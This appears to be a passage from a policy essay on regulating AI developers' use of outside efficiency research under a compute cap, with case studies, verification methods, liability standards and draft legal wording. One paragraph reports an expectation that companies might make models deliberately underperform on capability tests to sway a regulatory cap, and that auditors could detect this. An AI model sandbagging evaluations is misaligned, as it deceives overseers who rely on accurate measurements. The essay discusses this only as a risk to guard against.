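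This design requires little of the regulator, and developers keep access to every published fix. Its main failure is that methods from outside loosen the cap. If half of the gain comes from outside, a cap loosens in one year by a factor of 1.7 at g = 3 and 2.4 at g = 6. Over five years at g = 3, the factor is about 16.

Tarnwell could also benefit from new methods through published models, without adopting any method itself. An unlicensed laboratory could train a model with the newest methods and release it, and Tarnwell could download it and continue training it. A cap that counted only Tarnwell's own operations would miss those the laboratory used. Casper and colleagues note that regulators may want special treatment for developers who start from a model that has already passed a threshold. For a cap, the safest treatment is to count the original training too, using an estimate if the laboratory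 hasn't published a figure.

### A technique list

A regulator can instead decide which methods may be used in large training runs. In the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, an international technical body keeps an "AI Technique Whitelist", and training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only what is on it. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach that threshold, so hobbyists would rarely cross it. The list covers architectures, optimisers, data curation, data generation, ways of splitting a model across chips, and training algorithms. It doesn't cover techniques that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting.

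Before a run above the line, the developer must hand over all its training code, its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check the code against the list, and either side can refuse approval. Because engineers often adjust a run that goes wrong partway through, the technical body approves some small modifications in advance, and the developer reports any it makes.

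If a domestic regulator froze such a list on the day the law took effect, a licensed developer's multiple would stay at 1, however much outsiders published. That is the strongest result of any design. But every large run would have to wait for approval, and the regulator would need staff who understand training code about as well as the developer's do.

The main problem is getting the breadth of each entry right. An entry for "attention", the component that lets a Transformer relate words to each other, would admit almost any future variant of it. An entry for one published formula would exclude the harmless adjustments that every large training run needs. Data curation is even harder to list, since it consists of thousands of small choices that nobody would write down as a method.

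The list is also less useful outside the treaty. The treaty's research ban covers everyone, so an unlisted method in a training run is evidence that somebody broke the law. Under a rule that binds only developers, the method may have come from a student who was free to research it. Outsiders would also keep publishing, and developers would ask the regulator to add more methods each month. If the regulator approved most requests, the list would barely restrict adoption and would mainly add paperwork.

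### A waiting period after publication

The law could let a developer adopt a method only after some time has passed since publication. The AI Futures Project's nine-month limit on models used for AI research is similar, but the group doesn't propose a delay for methods.

With a wait of d years, usable effective compute after t years becomes

C × g^(s (t − d))

With a nine-month wait over a two-year period, g = 3 and s = 0.5, the multiple is 2.0, compared with 3 under free adoption. At g = 6, it is 3.1, compared with 6. The wait reduces effective compute by a third at g = 3 and by nearly half at g = 6. The AI Futures Project claims that its own limit also has a larger effect when progress is faster and therefore riskier.

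A publication date is easier to check than most facts in this field, and a paper's authors can set it without asking anyone. Developers would have to wait some months before using each method, but would keep the prospect of using it. The wait would also give outside researchers and safety testers time to find problems before the largest companies used a method at scale.

Like a quarantine on acquired methods, however, a waiting period delays the developer only once.

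Developers and friendly authors could also start the waiting period early by publishing a vague note. A researcher might post a paragraph on "adaptive step skipping" and finish the method eight months later. The period should therefore start on the day a skilled outsider could reproduce the method from the publication alone, a standard similar to the one patent law applies to inventors. The law would also have to specify whether Tarnwell may run adaptation experiments during the wait. If it may, the method will be ready for a full-sized run on the first permitted day.

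### Case-by-case review of changes

American nuclear plants work under a rule that separates changes an operator may make alone from those that need permission. The text is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, section 50.59 of Title 10. Every plant has a safety analysis report that describes its equipment, its procedures and the accidents its designers considered. Before changing anything described there, or running an experiment that the report doesn't cover, the operator assesses the change against eight criteria:

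- Four ask whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of a known kind of accident, or in the likelihood or consequences of an equipment malfunction.
- Two ask whether it could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result.
- One asks whether it would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
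- One asks whether it departs from the report's methods for evaluating safety.

If the answer to any of the questions is yes, the operator needs a licence amendment first. Otherwise it can go ahead, but it must write down its reasons and send the regulator a summary at least every 24 months. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends.

Tarnwell would file a description of its training recipe as the equivalent of the safety report. The main criterion would be whether a change raises effective compute by more than a small amount. Tarnwell could fix bugs, update software and adopt published methods that have little effect on efficiency, but it would have to apply for permission to use any others.

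The nuclear rule has been adjusted repeatedly. Operators once had to seek approval for anything that raised an "unreviewed safety question". NRC (1999), a paper by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a staff proposal to drop that phrase and allow changes that increase risk only minimally. A rule for AI developers would be more efficient if it allowed small increases in risk from the start, because a threshold of zero would send every software update to the regulator.

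In July 2026 the commission proposed to loosen the rule again. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, an operator may now need an amendment just to use a better analysis tool that departs from the method in its safety report. Under the proposal, the commission would review how an operator establishes that its models are credible, and some new tools would then need no separate approval. The chairman aimed to have a final version ready for review around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A research regulator could likewise give a single approval to Tarnwell's procedure for measuring savings, then spot-check the results.

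That approach would still need a fixed measurement method, or Tarnwell could switch to whichever test gave the lowest saving. The nuclear rule guards against this by letting an operator change an element of its evaluation method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same.

The main weakness is that small changes accumulate. Under the nuclear rule, each evaluation takes into account the changes the operator has already made. If Tarnwell instead measured each change against its latest recipe, 30 changes that each raised effective compute by 2% would together raise it by 81%, and none would need approval. The regulator should measure from a fixed starting point and set a yearly allowance, such as 10%. It should also shorten the reporting interval, because at g = 3 a developer could gain a factor of nine between two reports 24 months apart.

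A more basic difference between reactors and training runs is that most changes to a reactor aren't meant to make accidents more likely, whereas Tarnwell adopts an efficiency method because it raises effective compute. Almost every change worth making would therefore need approval. The baseline document would also go out of date quickly. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that the nuclear criteria may not readily apply to newer plants whose licences rest more on probabilistic risk assessment. A research regulator would face the same problem if a developer replaced its whole architecture.

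### A cap that falls as methods improve

The last design lets developers adopt published methods but lowers the cap to compensate. The regulator estimates m, the factor by which efficiency has improved since the law began, and sets the new cap at C/m, so that effective compute stays at C. After two years, if half the gain comes from outside at g = 3, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10^25. If all of it comes from outside and g = 6, the cap would fall to 2.8 × 10^24 over the same period.

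Any gain that the regulator can measure lowers the cap, regardless of who found the method, who paid for it or whether the developer's adaptation went too far. The regulator would need to revise the cap often. Casper and colleagues recommend that governments revisit their thresholds quarterly or every six months. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council of leading states approves it.

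The main problem is measuring yearly progress. Published estimates run from about 2× to 60×, depending on what they measure. If the regulator assumes yearly progress of g = 3 when the true figure is 6, and half the gain comes from outside, effective compute is twice the intended level after two years. If it assumes 6 when the true figure is 3, developers have half the intended level.

The AI Futures Project plans a similar feedback loop, in which measured capabilities determine how much computation companies must reserve for customers and safety work. It expects companies to try to influence the measurement, perhaps by making models underperform on purpose, but thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models on the tested tasks and having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of it.

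A falling cap also makes adoption nearly compulsory. In the g = 3 example, a developer that kept an older method, perhaps because it understood how the resulting models behave, would lose two thirds of its effective compute in two years. Under the AI Futures Project's ceiling on risk, by contrast, companies would have a reason to agree on algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. A regulator could reduce the pressure to adopt new methods by giving a higher cap to developers that commit to an approved older recipe.

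Lowering the cap eventually affects the licensing threshold too. Suppose companies need a licence above 10^25 FLOP and the cap starts at 10^26. At g = 3, with all the gain from outside, the cap reaches 10^25 after about two years and one month. From then on, an unlicensed firm could train larger models than a licensed one. To prevent that, the threshold has to fall too, which brings in smaller companies. The investor David Sacks objects even to a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a bill drafted by Anthropic, saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

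With half the gain coming from outside, the five designs give the following multiples of the original 10^26 FLOP after two years.

| Design | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Free adoption | 3 | 6 |
| Technique list, frozen on the first day | 1 | 1 |
| Nine-month wait | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Change review with an allowance of 10% a year | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Falling cap | 1 | 1, or 2 if the regulator assumes g = 3 |

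### Paying for publication

The leak so far comes from research outsiders would have done anyway, but developers could enlarge it by arranging for someone else to publish what they need. No such case seems to be on record, which is unsurprising, since no law yet gives developers a reason to try.

Tarnwell might fund a non-profit laboratory whose charter requires open publication, or persuade Pellam to sell consulting services and post its methods online. A Tarnwell engineer could also post an in-house discovery anonymously and then claim to have found it online. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, and one could fit in a forum comment.

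Having to share the method with competitors would deter some developers. But a developer that valued it at $100 million would still pay the $32 million that Pellam's method cost on average in the earlier example, even if six rivals used it free. Only a developer that cares mainly about staying ahead of those rivals would refuse.

Casper and colleagues address a similar loophole, in which a developer could publicly release a half-finished model and then leave its computation out of the new model's total because the half-finished model is now an open resource. They would still count the computation behind anything the same developer had released recently, for example in the six months before development of the new model began. Their definition of a developer includes formal partnerships between companies.

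A six-month ban on using a sponsored method would be too weak, because Tarnwell could wait it out and then use the method indefinitely. A permanent ban on the sponsor alone would still let licensed developers use each other's sponsored methods. If seven developers each sponsored one method that cuts compute needs by 10%, and each could use the other six, everyone's effective compute would rise by a factor of 1.88. The ban therefore has to cover all licence holders.

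If a method can be banned after it is published, companies could abuse the rule. Tarnwell could wait until a rival had built its system around a public method, then give a grant to the researchers who published it, making the method unlawful for everyone. Payments after publication should therefore restrict only the company that makes them.

Government policy can have the same effect even if no developer evades the rules. If companies had to publish their safety research, as the AI Futures Project proposes, they would also publish any capability progress that resulted. In its modelling, the group assumes that these by-products contribute as much as spending another 5% of a company's computation on capability research. Under free adoption, every developer could lawfully use the efficiency gains that the others published. If the law treats all discoveries by licence holders as sponsored, the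 results can still inform safety work without going into training runs.

### What a ban on adoption would cost

A ban on using published methods could also force a developer to leave faults in its models. Suppose outsiders release a filter that removes deliberately poisoned documents from training data, and the smaller dataset also cuts training computation by 5%. Under a strict ban, Tarnwell would have to train on the poisoned data or delay its run while it applied for permission. Most conflicts won't be this severe, because many safety measures make training more expensive and an efficiency rule wouldn't restrict them.

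Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that reduce risks to society without making models more capable, if the developer gives a justification that auditors can check. The poisoned-data filter would not qualify, since it reduces risks but also makes models more capable. A better exception would let Tarnwell use the filter immediately but lower Tarnwell's cap by the 5% the filter saves. Developers would then gain nothing by presenting an efficiency method as a safety fix.

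Competitors would still be free to use published methods. If half the gain comes from outside at g = 3, then after two years a foreign developer using those methods could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 3.3 × 10^25. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months in raw capabilities, and says that much of China's progress comes from copying American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. A research ban on American developers would give China less to draw on, which strengthens the case for banning discovery. A ban on adoption would not, and it would hold back only the companies that obeyed it.

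The same applies at home. At the full rate, an unlicensed company training at just under 10^25 FLOP with published methods could in about two years match a licence holder training at 10^26 FLOP with frozen methods. The licensing system would then cover companies that no longer had the most capable models. This seems the strongest argument against a long freeze that binds only licence holders.

Researchers might also publish less. University groups gain influence, job offers and sometimes donations when large companies use their work, and an adoption ban would remove part of that reward. Start-ups that publish to attract a buyer would also have less reason to publish. How much this matters is unclear, since academics published long before frontier developers existed, and conferences would still reward them.

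Less publication would slow the spread of methods, which supporters of a cap might welcome. But a regulator needs open research to know how quickly efficiency is improving, and a method that an unlicensed firm keeps secret is harder to measure than one in a journal.

The best rule seems to depend on how long the slowdown lasts. For about a year, letting developers adopt published methods freely, with firm limits on adapting them, is probably good enough. Over several years, only a frozen list of methods, a strict review of changes or a falling compute cap would hold effective compute down. The falling cap seems preferable because it lets developers adopt fixes and doesn't require the regulator to judge every method, though it depends on a measurement that nobody yet makes well.

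### Sample wording

The text below combines free adoption with a falling cap. The 3% limit, the six-month interval and the 12-month period are placeholders.

1. "Published method" means an efficiency method that anyone could read free of charge, in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it, before the licensed developer began to test it.
2. A licensed developer may use a published method and run adaptation experiments on it, subject to paragraphs 4 and 5.
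3. An experiment is adaptation, and not efficiency research, only if:
   - the developer has filed a plan that names the publication and the settings it will vary;
   - every element under test appears in that publication or in the developer's existing system;
   - the developer tests one published method at a time; and
   - experiments on that method use no more than 3 per cent of the compute cap, and the developer counts them towards the cap.
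4. No licensed developer shall use a published method if, before publication, any licensed developer found it, commissioned the research or gave it support that this Act does not permit.
5. If a licensed developer acquires the research team behind a published method, or pays its authors or their employer for a licence, within 12 months before or after publication, that developer shall treat it as an acquired method.
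6. A developer that discovers an efficiency method during adaptation shall deposit it with the regulator within seven days and shall not use it.
7. A developer may immediately use a method that corrects a safety fault, whatever its origin. The regulator shall then reduce that developer's cap in proportion to the computation saved, unless paragraph 8 already accounts for the saving.
8. Every six months, the regulator shall estimate how far published methods have reduced the computation needed for a given capability since this Act took effect, and shall reduce the cap in the same proportion.

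The phrase "existing system" in paragraph 3 allows Tarnwell to test a new optimiser in its own architecture, which no publication describes. It also lets Tarnwell adopt methods one after another, so over time it will learn something about combinations of them. This drawback seems acceptable because engineers can apply the test without a lawyer.

Paragraph 4 would become awkward over time. After a few years, a sponsored method might be in every textbook and training library, yet only licence holders would have to avoid it. The regulator could lift the restriction once it had counted the method's savings under paragraph 8.

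Under paragraph 5, Dunmere's last-minute publication wouldn't help Tarnwell. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, Tarnwell's effective compute would stay at 1.11 × 10^24, because it could use only the oldest group of methods. Its six licensed competitors didn't pay Dunmere or hire anyone from it, so they could adopt the newer group at once and reach 1.25 × 10^24 with those methods alone.

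## Testing the draft and proving compliance

Tarnwell would break the rules by using Dunmere's newer methods in a training run, but a competitor would not, because only Tarnwell paid Dunmere. An inspector might find the same lines of code at Tarnwell and the competitor. To enforce rules on outside research, a regulator therefore needs evidence that the developer used a method and evidence of where it came from.

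Suppose an inspector finds a method in Tarnwell's code that removes a fifth of the arithmetic from training. A Tarnwell engineer may have invented it, in breach of the research ban. Pellam may have developed it to Tarnwell's order, or a researcher hired from Dunmere may have brought it along. An engineer may also have found it in a preprint, which the wording on published methods allows. To show that the method came through a forbidden outside channel, the inspector has to establish:

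- that Tarnwell used it in a training run
- who developed it, and when they finished
- that Tarnwell ordered it, paid for it, licensed it or hired the people who knew it
- whether the public could read it before Tarnwell obtained it

### What code review can show

Six of the 28 verification mechanisms in Scher's catalogue are useful for outside research: review of training code, record-keeping, pre-registration, resident auditors, staff attestations and whistleblowers. Scher compiled the catalogue for a ban that binds everyone, and many of the other mechanisms, such as polygraphs and the monitoring of chip factories, have little to do with contracts and grants.

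Code review gives the best evidence of use. Scher argues that a group could do secret research on a few hidden chips but would still want the largest data centres for its final model, and those are hard to hide. The same holds for commissioned work, where Pellam's experiments may stay hidden but Tarnwell gains nothing until it puts the result into a large run.

Code review can't show where a method came from, because the code looks the same whoever found it. A match between Tarnwell's code and Pellam's files doesn't show which company copied the other, and Tarnwell's engineers can rewrite a method until no lines match. Reviewers would also pass a method that Tarnwell had secretly paid someone to publish, since they would recognise it from the literature. If a supplier used a new method to filter training data before delivery, Tarnwell's code would contain no trace of it.

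### Records and how to falsify them

The simplest record is a register in which the developer lists every grant, contract, shareholding, technology licence and team hire connected with AI research. This works well against a careless company, but a dishonest one will leave the deal out, so the register has to be checked against records held by others. Pellam's accounts would show the income. Tarnwell's tax return might also reveal the deal, because a company that claims the American research credit on a contract is telling the tax authority that it has a right to the results. But the credit on a $5 million contract is worth at most 20% of 65% of that amount, or $650,000, so Tarnwell could afford to give it up to hide the deal. The legislature would also have to let the tax authority share the return.

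A dated inventory proves that a deposited file existed on a certain day, but not that the method worked then. Before the cut-off date, Tarnwell could have an AI system write 10,000 variants of its training procedure and deposit them all. If a supplier discovered years later that one of them saved computation, Tarnwell could claim that it had owned the method all along. The regulator should accept an entry only with the results of the experiments that tested it.

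Code history is harder to fake. Developers keep their code in version-control software, which records who changed each line and when. But Git, the most common such program, lets users set the date on a change and rewrite earlier changes. Scher suggests fixing this with a cryptographically signed ledger. Each day the developer would send the regulator a fingerprint of its code, a short string that changes if anyone alters the files. Tarnwell could then no longer rewrite its history, though an engineer could still type in Pellam's method under his own name.

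The experiments around a change often reveal more about where it came from than the name of its author does. Real development leaves failed runs behind. If a complex method appears in one day, already tuned, with no earlier tests and no publication to copy, somebody outside the company probably developed it. Tarnwell could stage some failed runs, but they would use chips that inspectors monitor.

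Scher's record-keeping proposal includes meeting notes and logs of computing jobs, which the developer would hand over on request. He thinks this would be easier to introduce than resident auditors and more acceptable to companies, but would provide weaker evidence.

If pre-registration requires Tarnwell to file a dated plan naming a preprint before it tests the method, it can't search for a convenient publication afterwards. A dishonest developer could still receive a method from Pellam, find a loosely related preprint and register that, but the settings listed in the plan would then have to match what the engineers ran.

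### Attestations, auditors and informants

Scher proposes attestations, in which several employees from different divisions, perhaps five or more, periodically sign a statement that their organisation is doing no restricted research and plans none. He takes the idea from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which American chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts and face criminal penalties for false statements. Scher calls attestations cheap but expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary.

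For outside research, the weakness is that Tarnwell could pick signatories who know nothing about it. The head of a training team could sign in good faith without knowing that the procurement department paid Pellam. The regulator should therefore choose which posts must sign, including the heads of procurement, recruitment, university grants and acquisitions. Each should also sign a statement about specific facts, such as "this department paid no one to reduce training computation", which is easier to disprove than a general claim to have followed the law.

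Auditors who work inside a company full-time can compare these statements with what they see. Scher's model is the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at Tarnwell might notice that engineers visit Pellam every week, but would not see the work there. Pellam holds no licence and would have no auditor of its own, so the law would have to require Tarnwell to write inspection rights into its contracts, though a secret contract would not contain them.

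That leaves people who know about the deal and are willing to report it. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. On a $20 million fine, the reward would be $2–6 million. Even the smallest reward would match the whole firm's fee on Pellam's cost-plus contract in the earlier example, which was $2 million.

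Many of the best witnesses to outside research don't work for the developer, so a law that protected only the developer's employees would miss them. The treaty by Scher and colleagues protects employees, contractors, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives at risk of retaliation. It also voids any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting. A research rule should copy both provisions, because a contract with Pellam would almost certainly contain a confidentiality clause.

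These measures would not reliably catch a Tarnwell executive who pays a friend in cash for an idea that fits in a paragraph. They should work much better against a steady programme of outside research, which involves invoices and meetings and leads engineers to wonder where the methods come from.

### Actual knowledge, reason to know or strict liability

A recruit from Dunmere wrongly tells Tarnwell that a method comes from a public paper. Whether Tarnwell is at fault depends on the standard in the law.

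An actual-knowledge standard would excuse Tarnwell, and would reward managers for never asking. The CHIPS Act's limits on joint research and licensing apply only to companies that act "knowingly", according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, administers the chip subsidies). What a drafter means by that word matters a great deal. American rules on investment in AI and other sensitive technologies in countries of concern, such as China, define it broadly. Under the Treasury Department's *Knowledge* (2024), a person knows a fact if that person:

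- actually knows it, or is substantially certain that it will occur
- is aware that it is highly probable
- has reason to know it

An investor who fails to make a reasonable and diligent inquiry may count as having had reason to know. The Treasury Department's *Scope* lists what officials consider, including the questions the investor asked, the warranties it sought, the public information it checked, warning signs such as evasive answers, and whether it deliberately avoided learning something. Federal trade secret law, in the U.S. Code (2021), also applies to someone who "knows or has reason to know" that a secret was improperly obtained.

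Under this standard, Tarnwell would have to ask the recruit which paper described the method, and read it. If the paper didn't contain the method, or the recruit wouldn't name one, Tarnwell would have reason to know.

Under strict liability, Tarnwell would be liable even if it had asked every sensible question and the recruit had forged the paper. This is simple to enforce but harsh on honest companies, which might refuse to hire anyone from an efficiency start-up. Each consequence should probably have a different standard of liability. Tarnwell should have to stop using the method however innocent it was, since innocent use loosens the cap as much as deliberate use. A fine should require reason to know, and loss of the licence should require actual knowledge.

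The fine should reflect how much computation the resulting method saved. The Treasury's maximum penalty for breaking its outbound investment rules is a poor model because it depends on the value of the transaction. When the rules came out, the maximum was the greater of $368,136 or twice that value, according to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). On a $5 million research contract, that is $10 million. A developer that expected the method to be worth $100 million would treat the fine as part of the price.

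### Who has to prove where a method came from

Private lawsuits show how hard it is to prove that an employee took a method to a new employer. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken source code and other secrets to OpenAI. Eight people had left xAI at around the same time, and one engineer uploaded the company's entire source code to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI later withdrew its job offer to him.

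Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the theft or that the employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs (Reuters' *Federal judge dismisses xAI trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (2026)). She wrote that possessing a secret was not enough. In June she dismissed an amended complaint without letting xAI try again. That complaint relied on OpenAI's questions about recruits' past projects, which she considered a routine part of hiring (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). Both rulings concerned xAI's allegations, and no court examined OpenAI's code.

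A regulator would face the same problem if it had to prove that Tarnwell *induced* a recruit to bring a method. The sample wording on acquired methods avoids this by restricting use of the method, regardless of what Tarnwell said in the interview.

American courts disagree about who should bear that burden in trade secret cases. In 1981 an engineer, Larry Moore, sent a technical paper to a consultant for Kulicke & Soffa, which made machines that attach wires to computer chips. The company said it wasn't interested. Moore later learned that its machines used a technique he thought was his, and sued. The company replied that it had developed the technique independently, and the jury found in its favor.

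Moore appealed, arguing that the company should have had to prove independent development because it had the records. In *Moore v. Kulicke & Soffa Industries, Inc* (Becker, 2003), a federal appeals court called the question close but ruled against him under Pennsylvania law. The company had to produce some evidence of its own development, and Moore then had to persuade the jury that the evidence was wrong. The court noted that other courts and the leading legal treatises were divided. One treatise it quoted would presume wrongful use if the defendant lacked the skill to develop the process, but might leave the burden on the accuser otherwise.

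Tarnwell has the skill, so the treatise's approach would probably favour it in a private suit. Under a research ban, however, independent development is no defence. That leaves Tarnwell only a few lawful explanations: the method was public, it was in the inventory, the regulator approved it, or it came with a vendor's product. Each should be backed by a document that Tarnwell already has to keep, so it seems fair to make Tarnwell prove its case in civil proceedings. In an American criminal trial, the government would still have to prove every element of the offence.

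The burden of proof should shift to Tarnwell only when inspectors find an unexplained method in its system. If they have found no such method but allege that Tarnwell ordered research, they should have to prove the order, because Tarnwell can hardly prove that it never made an unwritten agreement.

### "Indirectly" and clauses against evasion

The words "directly or indirectly" cover a payment that reaches Pellam through a consultant or a charity, but they don't help if the developer finds a kind of transaction that the law never mentions. The Treasury's investment rules address this with an evasion clause. They normally exclude technology licences, consulting agreements and procurement contracts, but cover such deals if the parties use them to evade or avoid the rules.

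Such a clause lets a drafter keep the list of forbidden deals short, but evasion and compliance can look alike. If Tarnwell cancels its contract with Pellam and buys a training library from a chip maker, it has avoided the rule in the way the legislature intended. The clause should apply only when a deal gets the developer research it could not lawfully order, and that was the deal's main purpose.

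A general test works better than a list of named companies. When NIST consulted on the chip restrictions, one commenter warned that China could "easily create small, not genuinely independent R&D entities" faster than officials could track them (NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023)). A licensed developer could create laboratories in the same way. The consultation also revealed that the proposed rule set its affiliate threshold at 50% of the votes while the statute used 80%, and NIST removed its definition to avoid confusion. A research law should define an affiliate once and use that definition throughout.

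### Liability for the outside party

If the law punished Pellam for accepting Tarnwell's order, both sides of a secret deal would risk a penalty. But Pellam would also have to check every customer for links to a licence holder, and research it may otherwise lawfully do would become an offence because of who paid for it. Small firms might avoid the subject. Pellam would also have a strong reason to keep quiet, even though its staff are the most likely source of evidence.

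It seems better to leave the research lawful and punish the outside party only for deception, such as giving the regulator false accounts or knowingly helping a developer hide a payment. The drawback is that a contractor that appears honest risks little beyond losing the contract. Some firms would probably use this low risk to advertise to developers, though that would make them easy to find.

### Advance rulings and safe harbours

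Because many of these tests depend on degree, a developer will often not know in advance whether a deal is lawful. The Treasury's investment rules left investors to decide for themselves, with no case-by-case review. Congress then passed the COINS Act, which requires a process for people to ask whether a planned deal would be forbidden, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), a law firm's summary. The feedback can be confidential and non-binding, or the Treasury can publish it as anonymous guidance, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The Treasury has 450 days from the Act's effective date to revise its rules, and the old ones apply until then (National Law Review).

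Non-binding feedback may be too weak for a research rule. A university that turns down a grant on bad advice can't recover the lost year, and a developer that relies on favourable advice could still be fined. A binding answer would fix both problems, provided that it protected the developer only if the developer had described the deal completely. Tarnwell could abuse the process by submitting 20 versions of a contract to find the most generous one that passed. The regulator could discourage this by publishing each answer without names, so that competitors could use it too, and by charging for repeat questions on the same deal.

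A safe harbour is a set of conditions that guarantees a person won't be liable. The CHIPS restrictions protect older agreements in this way, and NIST offers no other exemptions or special licences, though it may negotiate mitigation agreements. Under another Treasury Department (2024) safe harbour, an American executive of a foreign company doesn't count as having directed a deal if they stay out of its approval, documents and negotiations. A similar rule would suit someone from Tarnwell who sits on the board of a linked company, as long as she also received no reports on its efficiency research.

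### Sample wording

The text below attaches a different standard of fault to each consequence. The 30-day period is a placeholder.

1. A licensed developer shall keep a register of its research contracts, grants, shareholdings, technology licences and team hires, and a record of the source of every efficiency method in its training system.
2. It shall send the regulator a daily fingerprint of its training code and experiment logs.
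3. If an efficiency method appears in its training system, the developer must prove that it came from a source this Act allows.
4. A developer shall stop using a method from a forbidden source, whether or not it knew the source. The regulator may fine it only if it knew or had reason to know, and may revoke its licence only if it knew.
5. A person has reason to know whatever a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have revealed.
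6. If the main purpose and effect of a transaction is to obtain research that a developer may not do or order, the transaction counts as ordering that research.
7. An outside party does not breach this Act by doing research. It commits an offence if it knowingly misleads the regulator or helps a developer to conceal a transaction.
8. Within 30 days of a written question about a planned transaction, the regulator shall give an answer that binds it if the question stated the facts fully. It shall publish the answer without names.

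### Eight cases under three drafts

The cases below test three versions of the law at a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The **narrow draft** bars only the company named on the licence from conducting efficiency research. The **middle draft** also binds the company's affiliates and adds the sample wording on commissioned research, university support and acquired methods. The **full draft** adds the sample wording on published methods, including the cap that falls as methods improve.

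| Case | Narrow draft | Middle draft | Full draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign laboratory that Tarnwell wholly owns does efficiency research | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A company does it in which Tarnwell holds 49%, without votes | Allowed | Allowed, but Tarnwell may not direct it or obtain unpublished results | As in the middle draft |
| A $5 million contract gives Tarnwell non-exclusive rights | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden, and no licence holder may use the method once published |
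| Tarnwell pays 30% of a university project and sees results early | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden, and no licence holder may use the published results |
| Tarnwell makes an unrestricted gift to a university group | Allowed | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |
| Tarnwell hires 20 of Dunmere's 25 researchers and buys a licence | Allowed, with every method | Allowed with notice, but only with older, listed methods | As in the middle draft, even if Dunmere publishes first |
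| A vendor's library cuts training computation by 15% | Allowed | Allowed if the vendor sells it to everyone and no licence holder asked for it | As in the middle draft |
| An unconnected preprint halves training computation after adaptation | Use allowed, adaptation forbidden | Use allowed, adaptation forbidden | Both allowed within limits, and the cap falls |

**The subsidiary.** Extending the rule to affiliates closes the gap in the narrow draft and adds little burden, since a parent can always stop work at a company it wholly owns. Company registers and payrolls also make it easy to prove who owns the laboratory and who works there. Under the Treasury's investment rules, an American parent need only take all reasonable steps to prevent forbidden deals by foreign companies it controls. That weaker duty makes more sense for a joint venture.

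Tarnwell holds 49% of the company's shares, and all three drafts let the company continue its research. The wider drafts restrict what Tarnwell gets from that research, which is hard to enforce because someone can pass on a result in conversation. If the shares carried votes, Tarnwell would be over the 25% threshold above which the wider drafts presume control. It would then have to rebut that presumption or stop the research.

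The contract gives Tarnwell only non-exclusive rights, but this makes no difference under the middle and full drafts, because Tarnwell asked for the research and paid for it. The two drafts differ if the contractor posts the method online a week before delivering it. Under the middle draft, the method is then public and no longer counts as acquired, so Tarnwell faces a penalty for ordering the research but can still use the method. Under the full draft, neither Tarnwell nor any other licence holder can use it.

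Under every draft, the university may finish and publish the project that Tarnwell funded. Under the full draft, however, six innocent competitors may not use the paper because Tarnwell's grant was unlawful. They can't see Tarnwell's grant register, so the regulator would have to publish a list of barred methods, and a competitor should be liable only for using a method after it is listed.

**The gift.** The sample wording on universities was meant to leave general gifts alone, but this case shows that it doesn't. Suppose Tarnwell gives a group $80,000 with no conditions, and the group spends $60,000 of it on a $200,000 efficiency project. Tarnwell has now paid for 30% of the project, three times the limit, without choosing the project or knowing about it. To prevent that, it would have to attach a condition to every gift. A safe harbour would be simpler. The one-tenth limits should apply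 only if the developer knew, or had reason to know, that its money would go to efficiency research.

In the team hire, the narrow draft stops the 20 researchers from continuing their efficiency work at Tarnwell but lets them hand over everything they have finished. The middle draft limits Tarnwell to Dunmere's older methods, unless Dunmere publishes the newer ones a week before signing. Tarnwell could then use both the older and newer methods, which would bring its effective compute to 1.39 × 10^24, compared with 1.11 × 10^24 under the full draft.

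The vendor library reduces the arithmetic as well as the running time, so it raises effective compute to 1.18 × 10^24. The full draft should lower the cap in response, but as written it counts only the savings from published methods. A vendor can sell a library without publishing how it works, so the regulator would miss the gain. The falling cap should count every efficiency method available to licence holders, including those they can buy but not read.

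Tarnwell may use the preprint's method under every draft, but only the full draft allows the adaptation experiments. Suppose the preprint reports a 30% saving in small models, and careful tuning raises the saving to 50% in large ones.

Inspectors could check Tarnwell's records to find out why the saving had grown. If the logs show that the engineers tried only the settings in the plan they filed, Tarnwell has adapted the method. If the code contains a step that is in neither the preprint nor the plan, Tarnwell has either discovered it or obtained it from someone else, and has to explain which.

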